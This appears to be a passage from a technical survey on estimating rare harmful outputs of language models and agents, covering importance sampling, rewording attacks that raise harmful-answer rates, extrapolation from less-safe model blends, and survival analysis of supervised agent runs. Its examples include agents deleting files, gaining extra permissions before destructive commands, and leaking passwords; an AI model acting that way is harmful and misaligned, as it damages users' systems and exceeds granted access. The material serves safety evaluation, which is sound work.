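The other main experiment used a program that crosses a small grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so most tests of 96 layouts included no such layouts, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. The risk score was regret, the gap between the program's reward and the best achievable reward. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. With a correction formula added to each, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

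Training lowered the highest probability of a leak in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude and squeezed the top scores closer together. Tightly packed scores are easier to forecast whatever their shape, so most of the large improvement probably came from this squeezing rather than from a straighter tail. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on a harder version of the game by rescaling the trained scores to roughly their expected original spread. After rescaling, the main method's forecasts were worse than the original model's.

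A gentler version limits both how far risks can move and how much the top scores can bunch together. It reduced squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, and most of that gain remained under the same check. These smaller figures are better evidence that training can make the tail itself more predictable.

In the first runs on WildChat prompts, both the main method and ordinary risk training made the models' replies collapse, but with the gentler version the models still answered normally. The forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that training had not used.

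Training against a measurement can also make it less meaningful. The password score covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

The method still needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. Collecting them takes a lot of work, which the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary. The method is most useful for a developer who expects to make many forecasts about similar sets of inputs and can collect the scores once. The unseen passwords were also tested with the same kinds of attack used in training. A kind of attack that appears in neither the training nor the test could still produce a worst case far above the line.

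## Estimating probabilities too small to sample directly

To forecast the worst case in a large deployment, a tester needs the elicitation probability of each test query. Many of these probabilities are too small to measure by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. In n independent samples, an event of probability p occurs np times on average, and the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(np). For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, reducing that error to 10% takes about 10 million samples.

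| Samples | Average number of events | Chance of seeing none | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 10% |

Estimating a probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rough estimate of the probability it considers would take around a million samples. Almost all of those samples are ordinary answers that provide little information about the rare one. Rare-event simulation reduces this waste by making the event more common during sampling and then correcting the estimate for the change.

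### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives output y, and let h(y) be 1 if that output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the behavior is then μ = Σ p(y) · h(y). Now take an alternative source q that produces the behavior more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

This is an average over outputs from q, so a tester can draw N outputs from q and compute

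μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

If q produces an output 1,000 times as often as the model does, that output gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average as long as q has some chance of producing every output the model could give that shows the behavior. The tester must also know the probability of each sampled output under both p and q, which usually requires access to the model's token probabilities.

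Suppose a model can give harmful instructions in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005. The true probability of harm is then 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The table compares two alternative sources that each give harmful instructions half the time.

| | Model | Balanced source | Lopsided source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.4999 |
| Probability of B | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
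| Weight of A | | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of B | | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

Of 1,000 samples from the balanced source, about 500 are harmful. The estimate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 3%. Plain sampling would need about 10 million samples to be as accurate.

With the lopsided source, about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples never produce B. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and it looks stable because every harmful output has the same weight. In most of the remaining tests, B appears once, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.00055, more than five times the true value. These errors cancel out on average, but hardly any single test gives an accurate estimate. If the source could never produce B, even the average would be only half the true value.

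Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the estimator's variance in a way that separates the frequency of the behavior from the match between source and model:

Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the source's outputs that show the behavior, which is one half for both sources above. D measures how far the source's mix of harmful outputs departs from the model's own mix. It is 0 for the balanced source and about 1,250 for the lopsided one. A tester can't rely on the sample to reveal a large D, because the source rarely produces the outputs that make D large.

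Long outputs make a close match harder, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the source makes each token of a 100-token harmful answer 10% less likely than the model does, the answer's weight is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. The method also assumes that the tester sees the whole output, so agent runs that stop early need waiting-time methods.

### Harmful answers from small open models

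*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues first measured how much a single answer per query can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful queries that used no tricks to get around safety training. For each query, they compared one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token, with 10,000 sampled answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

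| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

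Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries after 10,000 samples per query, even if every answer were harmless. The judge's error rate must be lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged answers to only 17.9% of queries, but it could be higher on models that refuse in a different style. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. For very rare behaviors, the judge's error rate may limit accuracy more than the number of samples does.

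The researchers' alternative source of answers was a copy of each model, with its internal activity changed to make harmful answers more likely. Stronger changes produced more harmful answers but made the copy less like the original, so they searched for the setting with the lowest expected error. Blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's ensures that the copy can produce every answer the original can.

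The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per query mostly agreed with plain sampling's estimates from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also helped with two milder failings, flattering the user and inventing facts, especially when they were rare. The comparison on harmful queries excluded those where plain sampling had found no harmful answer, so the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, have no independent check.

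The researchers then had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the difference, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. This is more evidence against assuming smoothness, since even a very accurate estimate for one wording can fail to predict how the model will respond when another user asks the same thing in different words.

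### Searching for rarer outputs

Importance sampling needs a source that already produces the behavior, which is hard to build if nobody has any examples. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead moved toward the rare outputs gradually. They studied TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They counted a story as a rare event if it had an unusually high reading age under a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

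If φ(y) is the reading-age score of story y, the researchers sampled from the tilted distribution

p_λ(y) ∝ e^(−λφ(y)) · p(y),

where a negative λ favors stories with high scores. To do this, their program cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and either kept the new version or went back to the old one. The new score affected the chance of keeping it. The program made λ more extreme in steps, and the researchers reweighted the samples from all the steps to recover the original probabilities.

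Plain sampling of 4.2 million stories produced few or no examples at the extremes. With about the same number of generated tokens, the tilted method gave estimates at those extremes, including some for stories orders of magnitude rarer. Doubling the run length changed some of these estimates by almost their full value, so Dorman and colleagues consider them likely to be right only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the rare stories the method found were highly repetitive, including one about a friend named "Trurururu" in which "ru" repeated dozens of times. A simple limit on repeated tokens would block many such outputs.

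A reading-age score rises gradually, so the program can use it to measure whether a story is getting closer to the target. A yes-or-no event, such as an agent deleting a database, gives no such guidance. Dorman and colleagues recommend finding a smoother quantity that correlates with the event. Yang and colleagues do this by separating the event from the signal that guides the search. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command, the search can favor delete commands in general, while the final estimate counts only the runs in which the agent also gained the permissions. The search signal can be too broad without biasing the result, but if it is too narrow, the source may rarely produce some of the ways the event can happen, just as the lopsided source almost never produced B.

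Yang and colleagues trained an altered copy of the model to serve as the source. They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. The events that were easiest to verify depended on particular tokens appearing. For those with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. For events on GPT-2 with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events in this test suite with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

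Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, so they don't need an alternative source. Their program pauses several times while the model is writing a batch of answers. At each pause, it copies the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky, and each answer starts with a weight of 0.01. The program might continue with 50 copies drawn from the risky pair and 50 of the other 98 answers. The copies share the pair's original total weight of 0.02, so each counts for 0.0004, and the others share 0.98, so each counts for 0.0196. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the harmful answers to estimate the probability of a harmful answer.

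This estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers, because the total weight of each group never changes. A poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. Testers can also change their definition of harm afterward and reuse the same samples, whereas an alternative source built for the old definition might rarely produce answers that the new one covers. The method depends on some early sign that an answer is heading toward harm, which Liu and colleagues look for in the model's internal activity. If a single token chosen by chance near the end makes an answer harmful, splitting the answers earlier won't help much.

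### Extrapolating from a less safe version

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) estimates how often a model complies with a harmful request by blending its token scores with those of a version that rarely refuses. The original model's share of the blend is α, so α = 0 gives the less safe version and α = 1 gives the original. Pernice and Aranguri measure the compliance rate at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extrapolate to α = 1. In their data, once the rate is below about half, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 would give a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

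One test of this method used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The goal was to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it beat importance sampling.

However, the test measured how well each method sorted the requests into two groups, so a method could do well even if all its estimated probabilities were ten times too high. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to importance sampling, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the version that rarely refuses, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned their source to stay close to the original. Importance sampling with a suitable source becomes accurate given enough samples, but more samples can't correct an extrapolation if the true relationship curves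 between the last measured blend and the original model. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

### When the input is what is rare

The methods above estimate how often a model gives a rare output to a fixed input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied models that always give their top-scoring token, so the randomness comes from the input. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each model and input type, they chose 256 tokens that the model outputs with probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation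 method to the equivalent of about 65,000 runs.

Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that led to the chosen token and reweighted them. For *activation extrapolation*, they instead ran the model on ordinary random inputs, recorded its internal activity just before the output, and estimated how often that activity would reach the region that produces the token. In the better version, they split each recorded activity pattern into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 patterns into about 4 billion artificial ones. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

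Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by recombination. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The results were disappointing for the researchers, who had hoped to develop alternatives to importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still have a good reason to pursue methods that don't search for inputs. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the behavior, and sometimes no feasible search can do so. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to work backward from it to the input. Searching for an input with a particular hash would fail and give an estimate of zero. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that hash at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

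Estimates of zero also make the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula tuned on the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a score that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also introduces another way to extrapolate from internal activity, called multilevel splitting. This method breaks a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the event has a probability of 1 in a million, but a tester can estimate each stage's probability with a modest sample.

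When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might therefore reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate.

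### Deducing a probability from a network's structure

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since adopted a more ambitious goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes estimating a network's average output *mechanistically*, by deducing it from the network's structure rather than generalizing from examples. If the output is 1 for catastrophic behavior and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of catastrophic behavior.

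Sampling and mechanistic estimation differ most clearly when the network's structure is unknown. Suppose a network accepts 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that have been tested. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator that assumes untested inputs give 0 unless it has an explanation for another value would estimate 100/2ⁿ. Its estimate would be higher only if it included an explanation of why the network outputs 1 that also applied to untested inputs.

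ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For any network, there should be an explanation no longer than roughly the list of its parameters. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, an algorithm with this explanation should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · (variance of the output),

which is the average squared error of sampling 1/ε² inputs. ARC requires this on average over many related questions about the network, because an explanation for one question could simply contain the answer. The explanation is for an algorithm to use and might be incomprehensible to people.

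ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million, or about 300 million for an error of 10% on each.

The method can use so few samples only if the conditions are independent. If the other two conditions held in just 1 of every 1,000 cases in which one of them did, the true probability would be 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher. A few million samples would almost certainly include no case with all three, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. Engineers who assumed that separately written programs would fail independently made a similar error. ARC's approach is only as good as its evidence from inside the network that the conditions are independent.

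ARC aims to match sampling rather than beat it in every case because some parts of a network may have no structure to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random calculations and there is time to check only 512 of them, no explanation will help much. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks because training gives them more structure.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has achieved its goal for one class of untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. The networks have random parameters, and their inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the values in one layer, along with some more complicated statistics, and uses them to calculate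 the same statistics for the next layer. It does this without running the network on any input.

According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm's running time grows more slowly with network width than sampling's does, so it is faster on wide enough networks. On networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than 1/100 of the computation.

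The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. By the formula for plain sampling, reaching a comparable error would take about 1,100 times as many samples. These savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimized it for their hardware. Its performance also gets worse as networks get deeper.

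The method relies on the parameters being random. In a wide random network, the values in each layer roughly follow a bell curve, and the algorithm only has to track the simplest departures from it. Training can make some complicated departures matter much more, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training, but calls the result so far only the base case of its research program.

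ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard the next step is, even for tiny networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about 1 time in 13,000 | A nearly exact estimate, far cheaper than sampling |
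| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that matches sampling |

For the 10-parameter model, the researchers showed that its errors come from two internal quantities that should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000. They used this to calculate the error rate directly by checking every case the model treats differently, but the number of cases grows too quickly for this to work on larger models. In the 432-parameter model, they identified what 5 of the 16 internal units do, but most of the others are more entangled. ARC has set this model as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. Language models have billions of parameters, so the research program is still far from estimating how often one of them would cause a catastrophe.

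### Which inputs to average over

Even a perfect estimator requires someone to specify the distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so their random inputs looked nothing like real conversations. An exact estimate for such inputs could still be irrelevant to how the model behaves for users.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. Such a distribution could include convincing signs that the year is 2032, the cue in Hilton's imagined model. But the estimated rate of misbehavior would have to be extremely small to be reassuring. Suppose inputs typical of 2032 are a billion times as common in real use by then as in the wide distribution. To keep the rate of misbehavior in use below 1 in a million, a developer would need to show that the rate in the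 wide distribution is below 10⁻¹⁵. Testers can't establish a rate that low by plain sampling, so ARC wants estimates that don't depend on finding an example.

At such low rates, strange inputs might also produce harmful-looking output by accident, so Wu and Hilton say the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude accidents. They also suggest using another generative model to define more realistic inputs. The estimate would then cover only the situations this second model can generate, weighted by how often it generates them.

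## Treating unfinished tests as censored observations

Suppose a tester samples up to 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts and stops sampling a prompt after its first harmful answer. One prompt produces a harmful answer on the 200th sample and another on the 600th. The other eight reach the limit without one. Their records show only that the first harmful answer would have come after the 1,000th sample, if at all. Statisticians call such records right-censored and handle them with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while many patients are still alive.

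Let the waiting time T be the number of the draw on which the first failure happens, and let C be the limit. The tester records min(T, C) and whether a failure happened. For an agent, T and C count turns instead of draws.

### Estimating a rate from unfinished runs

Assume for now that every draw from every prompt fails with the same probability p. A prompt that fails on draw 200 must first give 199 safe answers, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁹⁹ · p. A prompt that reaches the limit has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten records gives

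p² · (1 − p)⁸⁷⁹⁸,

which is highest at p = 2/8,800, or about 0.023%. This is the number of failures divided by the total number of draws.

| Treatment of the eight censored prompts | Estimated failure rate per draw | Share of prompts expected to fail within 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Count their 8,000 safe draws | 0.023% | 90% |
| Drop them | 0.25% | Almost 100% |
| Call them permanently safe | 0.25% for two prompts, 0 for eight | 20% |

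Dropping the censored prompts makes the estimate eleven times too high because it discards 8,000 draws without a failure. Counting those prompts as safe underestimates the risk. At a failure rate of 0.023%, a prompt has about an 80% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 draws, so a tester should expect about eight in ten prompts to pass even if none is safe. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on two failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.003% to 0.08%.

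### The survival function

A tester who doesn't want to assume a constant rate can estimate the survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), which is the chance that no failure has happened by draw t. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each draw tᵢ on which a failure happens, the tester counts the prompts still running (nᵢ) and the failures (dᵢ), then multiplies the shares that survived:

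Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all failure times tᵢ ≤ t.

Suppose the tester had stopped three of the eight clean prompts at draw 400 to save money.

| Draw | Prompts still running | What happens | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | One fails | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 400 | 9 | Three stop without failing | 0.90 |
| 600 | 6 | One fails | 0.90 × 5/6 = 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 5 | Five reach the limit | 0.75 |

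Each of the three shorter runs counts toward the estimate until it ends. Treating them as if they had survived all 1,000 draws would give 0.80, and dropping them would give 5/7, or 0.71.

The estimate stops at the longest limit, so the tester can't use these records to estimate what would happen at draw 5,000 without assuming a shape for the curve, such as a constant rate. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026), a paper on medical data, restricts its predictions to a fixed period for this reason.

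### When prompts differ in risk

A constant rate is rarely realistic, because some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose two of the ten prompts fail once in 400 draws on average and the other eight once in a million. A test of 1,000 draws per prompt would usually still show two failures and a pooled rate of about 0.02%. But only about 21% of such prompts would fail within 10,000 draws, far fewer than the 90% expected under a constant rate.

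The pooled rate also understates the risk for someone who uses each prompt once. The average chance of failure on a single draw is 0.05%, more than twice the pooled estimate. The pooled rate is lower because the tester stops sampling risky prompts early, so safe prompts supply most of the draws.

The *hazard* is the chance of failing on draw t after surviving all the earlier ones. In this example, it falls from 0.05% on the first draw to 0.005% after 1,000 draws because the risky prompts have failed and left the group. No prompt has become safer, so a tester who sees a falling hazard can't conclude that a model becomes safer the longer it runs.

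Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found a steep fall of this kind in 84,540 agent runs. They adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. About 6% of agents took the small reward at the start. If the hazard had stayed at that level, about 72% would have taken it by the end, but only about 17% did. At least part of the fall probably came from differences between models, because some, such as Llama-3.1-8B, tended to take the small reward early and others tended to wait much longer.

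*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to conversations of up to eight turns designed to push a model away from a correct answer. It estimates the hazard at each turn from features of the conversation so far, such as how far its meaning has drifted. A tester can then estimate how risk changes within a conversation, which a single failure rate doesn't measure.

### A lower bound on the waiting time for each prompt

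Differences in risk are a good reason to estimate the waiting time separately for each prompt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define a prompt's *time-to-unsafe-sampling* as the number of answers a model generates up to and including its first unsafe one. Many prompts would take too many samples to measure this directly. The researchers therefore predict a lower bound L(x) from the text of prompt x, such that

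P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α

for a new prompt X from the same source as the test prompts. The probability on the left is the bound's *coverage*. With α = 10%, at least 90% of new prompts should get through L − 1 answers without an unsafe one.

If answers are independent and the model's elicitation probability for prompt x is p(x), the ideal bound is

q_α(x) = log(1 − α) / log(1 − p(x)), rounded up.

For an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, this gives 1,054 draws. The average waiting time is 10,000 draws, but one prompt in ten would fail by draw 1,054.

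Testers don't know p(x), so Davidov and colleagues train a small language model to predict it, using 500 sampled answers for each training prompt. Because these predictions can be badly wrong, they also use conformal prediction, a family of methods that check a predictor against held-out cases and adjust its bounds until they are wrong no more often than the user allows. They replace α in the formula above with an adjustable level τ. A lower τ gives shorter, more cautious bounds.

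To choose τ, they need to know how many prompts in a separate calibration set fail before reaching their bound. They count only prompts whose limit was at least as long as the bound, and weight each by the inverse of its chance of getting such a limit:

estimated miss rate = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1{Tᵢ < q_τ(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}, where wᵢ = 1/P(Cᵢ ≥ q_τ(xᵢ)).

The term in braces is 1 if both inequalities hold and 0 otherwise. If a prompt had a one-in-five chance of a long enough run and failed before its bound, it counts as five misses. The extra four make up for similar prompts that the researchers didn't run for long enough. They then choose the highest τ for which the estimated miss rate is at most α at τ and at every lower level.

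### Spending a limited sampling budget

Large weights make the estimated miss rate noisy, as in importance sampling. AI testers can choose the limits, unlike medical researchers, who can't choose when patients leave a trial. Davidov and colleagues choose limits that keep the weights small.

They give each prompt either a full run, up to the longest bound under consideration, or no run at all. A run that stops short may be useless for checking the bound, and one that continues past it wastes samples. If a full run of prompt i costs fᵢ draws and the total budget is B, they choose the probability πᵢ of running it to solve

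minimize Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B.

In the solution, πᵢ is proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose half the prompts need 10 draws, half need 1,000, and the budget averages 100 draws per prompt. The best plan is to run all the 10-draw prompts and 19% of the 1,000-draw prompts, which gives an average weight of 3.1. Allotting 100 draws to every prompt would cover only 10% of the 1,000-draw runs and give an average weight of 5.5.

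The researchers also cap the length of a full run, which limits the largest possible weight, γ. With n calibration prompts, they prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For their main experiment, where γ was 2 and n was about 19,900, this guarantees coverage of at least 85.6% with 95% confidence. The guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the predictor, although a poor predictor may give bounds too short to be useful. It also allows successive answers to the same prompt to depend on one another, as they might when an attacker keeps revising an approach.

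### How well the bounds worked

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 simulated prompts with known risks. For 90% of these prompts, the chance of an unsafe answer was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the rest, it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The raw predictor missed the 90% coverage target. The optimized method stayed close to the target at every budget, and at larger budgets its bounds were close to the best possible length.

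The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, completed each sentence from its first half, and an automated classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. The researchers generated about 30 million completions. They compared average budgets of 10 to 1,200 completions per calibration prompt.

On this dataset, the raw predictor was too conservative. A simpler scheme that set limits at random, regardless of the prompt, gave unreliable bounds at small budgets. The optimized method again had close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its bounds were longer at larger budgets.

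The cap limits what the method can show about very rare failures. In the toxicity experiment, no bound could exceed twice the average budget per prompt, which was 2,400 draws at the largest budget. The ideal 90% bound reaches 2,400 draws when a prompt's elicitation probability is about 1 in 23,000. A prompt with a probability of 1 in a million therefore could not get a higher bound than a prompt with a probability of 1 in 23,000.

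The 90% figure is also an average over all prompts. If 5% of prompts came from attackers and the bound was wrong for all of them, overall coverage could still be 90%. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming 90% coverage within that group. This is a serious limitation because a developer might want to use the bounds to decide which prompts need no further checks. The bounds can also fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts, or if the classifier mislabels answers.

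### Updating the bounds as agents work

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, adapt this approach to tasks that arrive one after another. They predict an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent needs to complete each task. They raise the bound for later tasks after the agent exceeds it and lower it after the agent finishes within it.

When a run stops before its bound, nobody knows whether the bound was right. Counting every such run as a miss makes later bounds too long, and ignoring the missing errors makes them too short. Weighting the observed misses removes this bias, but Lotan and colleagues found that it still gave overly long bounds in practice. They therefore also use a model's prediction for the tasks they don't run. If ρ is the predicted chance of a miss and G is the chance of running the task up to its bound, they use

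- ρ as the error if they don't run the task;
- (1/G) + ρ(1 − 1/G) if they run it and the bound is wrong;
- ρ(1 − 1/G) if they run it and the bound is right.

Suppose G is 25% and ρ is 10%. A skipped task counts as 0.1 of a miss, and a task that finishes in time counts as −0.3. If the bound is right, these average to 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. The predictions cancel out on average even when they are inaccurate, but accurate ones reduce the noise.

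Lotan and colleagues tested this on coding, medical document retrieval and instruction following. They got coverage closer to the 90% target than with weighting alone, and the bounds were tighter. They suggest using the same framework for unsafe behavior. That would be harder when the behavior is rare, because the method would have very few observed failures to learn from.

### When stopping carries information

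These methods assume that once the tester accounts for the known features of the prompt or task, the stopping time gives no further information about when the failure would have occurred. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* calls this non-informative censoring. Davidov and colleagues satisfy the assumption by choosing each limit before they see any answers. If they gave extra draws to prompts whose answers were starting to look dangerous, their guarantee would no longer hold.

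The assumption that stopped runs are no riskier than the others often fails when someone supervises an agent. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times for up to 50 turns. The agent deletes important files in 10 runs, all at turn 30. A supervisor stops another 90 runs at turn 20 because the agent seems to be heading for trouble. The other 900 finish safely. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure rate, which relies on this assumption, is 10/910, or 1.1%.

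| What the 90 stopped runs would have done | Failure rate without the supervisor |
|---|---|
| None would have failed | 1.0% |
| They would have failed as often as the others | 1.1% |
| Half would have failed | 5.5% |
| All would have failed | 10.0% |

Every row is consistent with the same records. In 1975, the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that for any relationship between the waiting time and the stopping time, there is another explanation in which the two are independent and the records look exactly the same. More runs under the same supervisor therefore can't show whether the supervisor is good at spotting trouble.

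Without further assumptions, the records give only a range. Bounds that Arthur Peterson published in 1976 put the chance of failure by time t between

P(failure recorded by t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(failure recorded or run stopped by t).

For the company's agent, this range is 1% to 10%. If the supervisor had stopped only 5 runs, the range would be 1% to 1.5%, so the bounds are most useful when interventions are rare.

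The company may also want to know how often the agent fails with the supervisor present, which it can estimate directly from the records as 1%. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a commentary on clinical trials, recommends stating which of these questions a study is meant to answer. The company needs the supervised rate if it will keep the same supervision, and the unsupervised rate if it plans to let the agent run alone overnight.

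Some dependence between failures and stopping is harmless. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* gives the example of clinical trials whose end depends on the number of events so far. A tester could similarly stop all runs after the tenth failure. That decision depends on recorded failures, not on a hidden sign that a remaining run is about to fail.

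### Why agent runs end

Different endings call for different treatment.

| How the run ends | Does stopping suggest that a failure was near? | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a turn limit set in advance | No | Estimate survival up to the limit |
| It uses up a token budget | Possibly, if the tester counts time in turns | Count time in tokens |
| The agent finishes or gives up | The opportunity for failure in that run has ended | Report the share of runs that fail |
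| A person or monitor intervenes | Often | Report a range, or continue some runs in a sandbox |

A token budget can cause bias because a struggling agent may write more at each turn and run out in fewer turns. If struggling also makes misbehavior more likely, the riskiest runs end after the fewest turns. Some agents in AISI's simulations used up their budget while still stuck at an early stage of an attack. Measuring time in tokens rather than turns makes the limit the same for every run.

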